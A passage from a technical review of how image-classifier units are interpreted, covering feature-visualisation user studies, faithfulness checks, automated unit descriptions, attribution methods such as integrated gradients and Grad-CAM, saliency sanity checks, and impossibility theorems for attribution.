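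The user study for VITAL relied mostly on ratings. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a picture of a class matched its name, and how well a picture of a hidden unit matched the photographs that activated the unit most. Participants also wrote their own labels for pictures of classes. VITAL's pictures received far more ratings of 4 or 5 than those from the other methods. The labels people wrote for VITAL's pictures were also closer to the true class, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

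The labelling task is a fair test of whether people can recognise what a picture shows. The ratings for hidden units are less informative. VITAL builds its pictures to match the statistics of a unit's top photographs, so people can be expected to find the two similar. Neither these tasks nor the blinded ratings in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* required anyone to predict what else would activate the unit.

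None of these experiments tested an activation grid or an atlas. Researchers could adapt the task by showing people the picture from one cell of an atlas and asking which of two photographs produced an activation vector in that cell. Accuracy may be modest, since it was 64% for single synthetic images, though whole vectors may be easier to recognise than single units. The experiments also do not show whether accurate predictions help people find a network's faults, or whether a network processes synthetic images the same way as photographs.

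### A small test for a team's own units

A team can run a useful version of the test with ten people, in perhaps 15 minutes each:

1. Choose 40 units at random from the layer. Picking units with clear pictures would make the layer look more interpretable than it is.
2. Rank a large set of photographs for each unit. Divide the top 45 into nine bands of five, and make five reference sets by taking one photograph from each band, so that the sets are about equally strong.
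3. Pair each set with two new photographs, one from the next five in the ranking and one from the bottom. Leave out the weakly activating reference images, so that people can't answer by elimination.
4. Make a control version of each question, with nine reference photographs from the middle of the ranking.
5. Give each person one question per unit, 20 real and 20 control, in random order and without saying which is which. Arrange the questions so that each unit gets five real answers and five control answers.

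This produces 200 real answers and 200 control answers. Guessing averages 50% correct and, with 200 answers, will usually score between 43% and 57%. The real questions should therefore score above 57% and at least ten points higher than the controls. These margins assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same person or about the same unit are related, so a result just past the threshold calls for caution.

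Five answers are too few to judge a single unit. Someone guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so among 40 units, at least one perfect score is likely even if everyone is guessing. For a unit that matters, 30 answers are more reasonable, and guessing produces 20 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time.

If the team plans to use its labels for ordinary images, it should repeat the test with new photographs from around the 95th percentile. It could also collect another 200 answers to test whether adding four synthetic images to the nine reference photographs improves people's predictions.

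## Check the pictures against the unit's behaviour on ordinary inputs

People can understand a picture that isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't match how the unit treats real inputs. For example, someone may correctly recognise whiskers and fur in a synthesised image and still not learn that the unit also responds to cars. Researchers can study faithfulness without participants by measuring activations. People's accuracy at predicting activations depends on both how well they understand the picture and how faithful it is, so researchers can't tell from a low score alone which is the problem.

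### Do synthetic and real images activate the same units?

If a synthesised picture of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used this as a sanity check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They made ten pictures for each of ten randomly chosen classes in InceptionV1, using the 2017 recipe. Class outputs suit this test because we know what they should respond to, which isn't true of hidden units.

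At each layer, the researchers measured the similarity between the activations for:

- two photographs of the same class, which is the most similarity a good picture could hope for
- two photographs of different classes, which is the similarity between unrelated images
- a synthesised picture of a class and a photograph of that class.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each image, then compares the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. The researchers then rescaled the result for the synthesised pictures:

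(*s*ₛᵧₙₜₕ − *s*_different) / (*s*_same − *s*_different)

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a cat and a pizza, and 0.21 between a synthesised cat and a photographed cat. The rescaled similarity is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so the synthesised cat is barely more similar to a real cat than a pizza is.

Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, synthesised pictures were only about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of other classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

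A low score in the earliest layers would be acceptable, since a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show the right parts. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because many units there respond to parts of objects. The rise near the end is only mildly reassuring. The class score is a weighted sum of the last block's activations, so any image with a high class score must resemble real examples in that block to some extent.

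To test whether a network processes any unfamiliar image differently, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same classes, and NINCO, a collection of objects outside those classes. The network still processed two photographs of the same kind of object from these collections more similarly than a synthesised picture and a photograph, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though synthesised pictures may be far stranger than anything in either collection.

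Layout may explain some of the difference. The comparison treats every position in a layer separately, so a picture with snouts all over it can differ from a photograph with one snout in the middle, even if both activate the same snout detector. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would have helped separate the effect of layout from other causes.

Geirhos and colleagues tested one recipe on the class outputs of one network, which is too little to support their conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results, and they recommend running the check on new methods. Newer methods might well do better, because MACO's pictures were closer to real images in the networks' inner layers than the 2017 recipe's were.

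A picture can pass this check without being faithful. If a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, although the cows are irrelevant. Top examples pass automatically because they are real photographs. The same paper shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on ordinary images.

### What the extremes leave open

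Geirhos and colleagues also studied what a person could learn about a unit from a perfect visualisation. Their theorem assumes the person knows which inputs activate the unit most and least, and the activation for each. The person must then predict the unit's activation for any other input.

A guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum can't be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, without further knowledge of the unit, no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the interpretation does no better than the halfway guess.

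Suppose an image has a single pixel, and two units output 0 when it is black and 10 when it is white. Unit A rises to 9.9 as soon as the pixel is slightly lighter than black, while unit B stays below 0.1 until the pixel is almost white. Their visualisations are identical, but at medium grey unit A outputs about 9.9 and unit B about 0.1. A person who sees only the visualisations and guesses 5 is wrong by about 4.9 for either unit, and any other guess is worse for one of them. A second theorem shows that the person can't be sure whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

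If we know that the activation follows a straight line as the pixel gets brighter, two points determine the line, so the activation at medium grey must be 5. Knowing only that the activation never falls doesn't help, because that is true of both units. With more than one pixel, even a straight-line relationship isn't always enough.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible unit. Two units can have the same pictures, so a viewer's guesses can be right for one and wrong for the other, and the viewer can't tell from the pictures which unit they have. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces units like A and B, which the paper leaves as an open problem, so it is compatible with people doing better than chance in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The same argument applies to top examples and is a good reason to measure activations between the extremes, although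 a limited number of measurements can't guarantee how the unit behaves on other inputs.

Simpler units may be easier to interpret, but the evidence is weak. Among 84 InceptionV1 units, people scored higher on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimisation (a correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and score). A second measure of simplicity showed no relationship with the scores.

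### Stronger than any photograph

The synthetic images that Bladon and Bent made for a model of brain activity show why extremes are hard to interpret. The model predicted a response of 0.080 in a face-selective region for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. It predicted 0.339 for the optimised image. Nobody measured these responses in a real brain. Bladon and Bent also tried only one photograph, and a different one might have scored higher.

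The optimised image contains facial features, so it points to the right category. But about three quarters of its predicted response lies beyond what the photograph produced, and it isn't clear which parts of the image account for the excess. A colour version scored 0.343 and had a fine, unnatural texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent think contributed to the response. Their clearest face did not have the highest score. They warn that conclusions drawn from such extremes may reflect quirks of the model instead of what the region represents.

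An image optimised for one target may have a higher predicted response in another. The image optimised for V3, an early visual area, had a predicted response of 0.179 in V3 but 0.251 in V4, the next area along.

The same problem applies to a unit in an image classifier. Suppose photographs activate it between 0 and 10, while a synthesised picture reaches 40. The picture shows what can push the unit to a level it never reaches in normal use, and different features may matter between 0 and 10. Recording the picture's activation beside the highest activation in the dataset makes this gap visible.

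Geirhos and colleagues found that the gap was large in an ordinary ResNet-50 and smaller in one trained to resist adversarial examples. In the second network, some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its synthesised picture did.

### Units that respond to an absence

Some units depend on things their pictures never show. *What is Missing?* says that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. For this to happen, the concept must have a negative connection to the unit, and something else, such as another feature or a constant, must activate the unit.

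A unit might help a network distinguish Border collies from Leonbergers, another breed of dog, by computing 2 × (collie features) − 3 × (Leonberger features). A photograph that scores 2 for collie features and 0 for Leonberger features would give an activation of 4. Raising the Leonberger score to 1 would lower the activation to 1.

The top examples will be collies without Leonbergers, so the unit looks like an ordinary collie detector. Standard synthesis also hides the unit's response to Leonbergers, because the gradient for Leonberger features is negative and the optimiser removes any trace of them from the picture. Making the picture clearer or more realistic doesn't solve this, because an image that strongly activates the unit should not contain those features.

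The remedy in *What is Missing?* is to look for inputs that *minimise* the activation, using values from before the ReLU step. To test it, the researchers took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in a network's final layer. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into one corner of each and measured the average activation:

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
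| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. This is not very surprising, because most units have some negative connections, so some input will usually lower their activation, and the researchers chose these patches because they lowered it.

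It matters more whether such units affect the network's answers. For each correctly classified photograph, the researchers found the most important channel in ResNet-50 and pasted the eight patches that activated it least into the photograph. The answer changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch can also change the answer by adding evidence for another class, as a patch showing a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. This smaller difference is a better estimate of the effect of suppression, though it may be low because the patches targeted only one channel.

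A network can also keep a bias that someone has tried to remove, because it can use the absence of a feature as evidence. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which all the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had a colourful patch beside them. During training, they penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It then classified 77% of photographs without patches correctly, but only 17% of malignant lesions with patches, presumably because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

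Also penalising this use of the patch raised the two figures to 81% and 43%. Some of the bias clearly remains, since accuracy on malignant lesions with patches is still 43%. The paper describes the bias as removed because a network trained on unbiased photographs also scored 81% on those without patches.

### Test a reading as a hypothesis

A picture is best treated as a source of hypotheses. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which studies neurons in models of computer code, divides a reading of a neuron into a set of inputs and a rule for turning their activations into a statement. It also measures the neuron's ordinary behaviour separately, which gives the statement something to be compared with. The same approach works for an image unit:

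1. Write the reading as a claim that could be wrong, such as "Unit 3 responds to cat faces and nothing else."
2. Measure the unit on a broad set of ordinary inputs to learn which activations are unusually high or low.
3. Collect inputs with the supposed feature. Make a copy of each with the feature removed and everything else unchanged.
4. Make a second copy with an equally large change somewhere else, because the editing itself may affect the unit. Also collect inputs with things that often accompany the feature, but without the feature.
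5. Measure the activations. The reading predicts high values only when the feature is present.
6. Look through the ordinary inputs that activate the unit strongly but lack the feature. Revise the claim to account for them, then test it on new inputs.

*From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes a similar test for brain regions, again using predicted responses. Without edited images that removed the concept, a large fraction of the regions the test identified would have been false positives.

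*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) offers a useful scale for step 2. It generates images from a written description of a monkey's visual neuron and ranks the neuron's predicted responses to them against those to natural images. Images of something that excites the neuron should rank near the top, and images of something that suppresses it near the bottom. As a control, the study applied the same small shifts, rotations and size changes to random photographs as it did to the generated images. The photographs ranked near the middle, so the adjustments alone didn't explain the extreme responses.

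Suppose the nine top examples for unit 3 in the toy layer are all cats, and a researcher who doesn't know that it also responds to car fronts writes the claim in step 1. On ordinary photographs, nine activations in ten are below 0.5. The researcher then tests 20 images of each kind:

| Images | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Cats with visible faces | 4.0 |
| The same cats, with fur painted over their faces | 0.3 |
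| The same cats, with an equal area of background painted over | 3.9 |
| Dogs in the same rooms | 0.2 |

Removing the face almost eliminates the activation, while an equally large change elsewhere has little effect, which supports the first half of the claim. But the second half is wrong. When the researcher looks at 100 ordinary photographs with activations above 3, 80 show cats and 20 show cars from the front.

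Perhaps the unit detects two shiny round objects side by side, which would cover both eyes and headlights. The researcher tests this idea along with the simpler one that the unit has two meanings:

| Images | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Cars from the front | 3.9 |
| The same cars, with their fronts painted over | 0.4 |
| Cars from behind | 0.2 |
| Cats with closed eyes | 3.8 |
| Two round lamps on a wall | 0.3 |

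Closed eyes barely change the unit's activation and lamps don't activate it, so "shiny round objects" is a poor explanation. "Cat faces or car fronts" fits all the results. To check for suppression, the researcher finds the patches that activate unit 3 least and pastes them into the cat photographs. If these patches and random patches both lower the average activation to 3.8, there is no sign that unit 3 encodes an absence.

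*What is Missing?* points out that removing something from a photograph means putting something else in its place, and the replacement may also affect the unit. It is therefore better to try several kinds of replacement than just one.

### Let a program write and check the descriptions

Testing thousands of units this way by hand would take too long. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the process for units near the end of a network. Its method, SIEVE, first drops units that show no clear preference, keeping a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median. It then takes the 20 images that activate each remaining unit most strongly.

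SIEVE crops these images to the part that activates the unit and groups similar crops, so that a polysemantic unit can have several descriptions. CLIP chooses two phrases for each group from a fixed list, and an image generator makes pictures from each phrase. The phrase's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real images do. For one unit in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although CLIP had chosen both phrases for crops of the unit's top images.

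On ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. This comparison favours SIEVE because it discards every description whose rate is below the initial average and then recalculates the average. If four descriptions have rates of 100%, 80%, 40% and 20%, their average is 60%. Discarding the last two raises it to 90% without improving any description. Without this verification step, SIEVE scored 72.87%, still clearly better than CLIP-Dissect, though some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult units at the start.

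The generator must also be able to produce the kind of images the network takes as input. SIEVE's rate was 75.45% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.40% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes. Both rates were well above CLIP-Dissect's.

SIEVE tests its descriptions once, whereas *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to write better ones. LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses their scores to propose a new description. An image generator then draws five pictures of it, and the description's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to summarise the best three descriptions. LINE keeps the description with the highest score.

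For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE's final description was "weightlifting". On average, the final description was not on the starting list for 25% of units.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in each of six networks. They estimated how often a picture generated from a method's description of a unit would activate that unit more than a random photograph would. A score of 0.5 is chance. LINE scored 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect, the next best, scored 0.84. LINE probably benefited from using the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, its score fell but remained above those of the other methods. The researchers also note that this measure fails some published sanity checks.

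They therefore ran a second test without generated images. Another model scored how well each real photograph matched a unit's description, and they correlated these scores with the unit's activations. LINE again came first, but its average correlation was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the next method. Low values are partly expected, because the matching scores also vary among photographs unrelated to the description. Even so, this result only weakly supports their claim that LINE's descriptions fit the whole range of a unit's activations.

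They also used an image editor to remove the described object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching unit to almost zero. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or added visible faults, so it was unclear whether the description or the edit was wrong.

The main scores for both methods test only whether images that fit a description activate the unit, so "cat face" would get an excellent score for unit 3 even though the unit also responds to cars. SIEVE would reveal the cars only if some appeared among the 20 top images. LINE might miss them entirely because it keeps searching for the highest-scoring description, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that it can explore just one meaning of a polysemantic unit. LINE's record of every description it tried helps a little, since a high score for "car" would stand out beside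 "cat face". A more reliable check is step 6, looking at ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly but don't fit its description.

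## Use attribution to connect a decision to pixels and hidden units

We can describe a unit accurately, as with the toy layer's grass detector, without knowing whether it affects the network's answer. Attribution methods address this question but often give different results, partly because "contributing" to an output can mean several things.

### The gradient and its blind spot

The simplest method, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps in 2013, takes the network's score *S* for a class and computes its gradient for every pixel:

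*Mᵢ* = |∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*|

A large value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Hegazy's *Deep Learning Interpretability* calls this sensitivity and distinguishes it from attribution in the strict sense, which divides the score itself among the pixels.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how far apart the two can be, using a function with a single input:

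*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient method gives *x* no importance. But *x* is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in an image network when the image contains more than enough evidence for the answer.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

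IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so they depend on the baseline. In the example, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. Both scores are correct, because each explains the change from a different starting point. With a black baseline, a black pixel in an image has *xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised.

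Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

Methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients but assign credit differently. For example, when the output is the smaller of two inputs and the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik, one of these methods, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients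 only when the type of method and the path are fixed in advance.

### From pixels to detectors

Attribution also works at a hidden layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation:

contribution of unit *j* = *aⱼ* × ∂*S*/∂*aⱼ*

In the toy layer, the gradients are the output weights, so the contributions for the image of the dog on the lawn, with activation vector (3, 5, 0), are again 6 for unit 1 and 0 for the other two. Unit 2 would contribute 0 even if its activation rose to 500, because its output weight is 0. No picture of unit 2 could show this, because the picture depends only on the connections leading into the unit.

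Unit 3 can affect the decision even though its score is 0. If the unit has a negative weight for "dog", its inactivity keeps the dog score higher than it would be with a cat in view, but the formula doesn't include this effect.

In a deeper network, the formula is only an approximation because it assumes that the score would fall in a straight line as the activation fell to zero. Like the input gradient, it can therefore give zero for a unit that affects the score. For example, if a unit with an activation of 2 feeds the function *f* above, its calculated contribution is 2 × 0 = 0. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to internal neurons, which deals with this problem but again requires a baseline.

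A convolutional layer has a separate product for each unit at each position. Suppose the toy layer covers two positions, one on the dog and one on the lawn, and the activations above are totals over both:

| Position | Unit 1 (snout) | Unit 2 (grass) | Unit 3 (cat or car) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Lawn | 0 × 2 = 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

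The totals on the right form a coarse saliency map, which shows where the evidence was in this photograph. The totals along the bottom show which detector supplied it. The class labels on an activation atlas also come from averages of scores like these.

Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method for hidden layers, produces a map of positions. It first averages the gradient for each channel *k* over all *Z* positions, then uses these averages to weight the channels' activation maps *Aᵏ*:

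*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*Aᵏ*ᵢⱼ

*M* = max(0, Σₖ *αₖ Aᵏ*)

In the toy layer, the averages for the snout and grass channels are 2 and 0, so the map is 6 on the dog and 0 on the lawn. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, which often has only 7 by 7 positions. The smooth patch of colour over the photograph comes from enlarging this small map. Grad-CAM also replaces negative values with zero, which hides any evidence against the class.

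Neither kind of total shows what a channel responds to, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* displays each channel's attribution beside a synthesised picture of what activates the channel and a heat map of where it was active. A viewer can see, for example, that a floppy-ear detector supported the label "Labrador retriever".

The article suggests that probably no existing attribution method is quite right, and it warns that adding up scores across positions or channels loses a lot of information. Its spatial maps also use gradients that were altered to remove noise from the pooling steps, so they describe a slightly different network from the one that classified the photograph.

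Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, combined the two kinds of method to study a network that counts bacterial colonies. The network has trouble distinguishing between clusters of three or more colonies. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main problem is how similar the clusters look, whereas the network's designers had blamed the shortage of large clusters in the training data. They used Grad-CAM maps, synthesised pictures and plots of the final layer's activations. The synthesised pictures covered 8 of the network's 370 convolutional channels, so they can have been only a small part of the evidence.

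### Randomise the network and see what changes

A saliency map that traces an object neatly can look like a good explanation even if it reveals little about the network. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws similar outlines without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether popular methods depend on what a network has learned.

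In the first test, they made maps for Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1. They replaced the weights in its top block with random numbers and made the maps again, then continued down the network until, after 17 stages, no learned weights remained. In the second test, they trained small networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. They then compared these networks' maps with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

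Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, as they should, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which produces very sharp maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies them by Grad-CAM's map and has the same problem.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the pixel's own value. Suppose four pixels have values of 10, 0, 8 and 1:

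| | Gradients | Pixel × gradient | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 10, 0, −8, 1 | 10, 0, 8, 1 |
| Random network | −1, 1, 1, 1 | −10, 0, 8, 1 | 10, 0, 8, 1 |

The two largest scores have changed sign, yet a heat map of absolute values looks exactly the same.

### The dispute over the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may well respond to it, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight it too. In that case, similar maps from the two networks are not evidence against the method.

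They designed tasks in which the maps for a random network and a trained one ought to differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso that determined the label and a baboon that didn't. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The published evidence is mostly a few example maps, but these are enough to show that Guided Backprop *can* depend on the network.

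Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two other objections. One is that the test favours noisy methods. A common similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, and two maps of pure noise don't vary together, so a method that produces noise gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be partly why they do well.

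Their other objection is that randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass some layers, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

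Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop predicted the effect of covering parts of a photograph much better than plain gradients did. This is a reason not to reject the method because of the randomisation test alone. However, a method based mostly on the image might also predict such effects well when each photograph has one prominent object.

The objection about lower layers is convincing for partly randomised networks, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain that. Neither paper disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. It seems reasonable to distrust a map that stays the same after full randomisation, but not to assume that a map is faithful because it changes, or to rank methods by how much their maps change.

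The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) ran the test on LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide a photograph into patches and estimate each patch's effect. On two networks, edge directions in the maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86, even though the ranking of pixels by importance had changed a lot. The edges came from the outlines of the patches, which both methods take from the photograph.

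### What a score says about changing the input

People often want to use attribution scores to predict the effect of a change, such as removing a watermark from an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from many popular methods can't guarantee a better prediction than guessing.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

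With a single input, the problem is easy to see. Here are three functions with the same output at the baseline, 0, and at the input, 2:

| Function | Integrated gradients at 2 | Gradient at 2 | Effect of raising *x* slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*/2 | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| 2*x* up to *x* = 1, then 3 − *x* | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, so a user who sees only the score can't tell which way the output would move.

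The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A black image usually works as such a baseline. The second is that the model could be any member of a family rich enough to combine whatever behaviour the user is asking about near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

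A user then has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. For any way of using the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

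Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about visualisations, this result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model. It doesn't show that the scores usually mislead on trained networks. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where most attribution methods do recover the model's behaviour, or to the plain gradient, which reliably answers questions about small enough changes, though perhaps not about the larger changes that people care about.

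Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The image tests varied one pixel at a time, though, and a single pixel rarely matters much, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can find an important region.

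The scores still account for the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change does by making it and running the network again. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing one specific change, such as blacking out the watermark, takes only one extra run.

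Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a dog's left and right eyes are equally informative. One trained network may rely more on the left eye and an equally good one on the right, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. This matters more to someone who wants to learn about dogs than to someone inspecting one network. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single correlated group can make ordinary attribution fail even for simple functions, and suggests scoring groups of features instead.

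### Which methods are faithful now

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 have not found a method that is faithful on every kind of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. One measure was how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The rankings of methods on two different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

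The box is a generous target, since a random point falls inside it 61% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured the share of each map that lay on the object's exact shape, for which a random map scores 0.18. The results for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the photograph, include:

| Method and measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
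|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, highest point in box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| VarGrad, highest point in box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM, share on object | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, share on object | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B, a type of transformer, falls to 0.51 on the stricter measure. Grad-CAM does worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. No method that Nishankar and colleagues tested on the stricter measure scored above 0.60 on any network.

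These measures test whether a map highlights the object, not whether it faithfully shows what the network used. If a network recognises a tench by the hands holding it, a faithful map would highlight the hands and get a low score. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found none of 11 existing methods consistently faithful, but the same caution applies because it judged them by overlap with marked regions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks don't reliably score better on such measures.

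Removal tests measure faithfulness more directly. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Both tests require a replacement for the missing pixels, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement changes which methods score best on the deletion test.

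Even for a linear model, which input seems more important depends on how the inputs are changed. For the function 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (1, 5), setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so *x*₂ seems more important. But adding 0.5 to each input in turn changes the output by 1.5 for *x*₁ and only 0.5 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ seems more important. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the first ranking and the plain gradient gives the second, so which method does better depends on whether the test sets inputs to zero or adds a small amount to them.

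The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but this was because methods got 80% of their score while the image was still very unlike a real photograph. No existing replacement that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image natural enough for the network. They got a better compromise by using MACO to synthesise an image that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer, so feature visualisation may help to test attribution. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, which is simpler but can hide disagreement between them.

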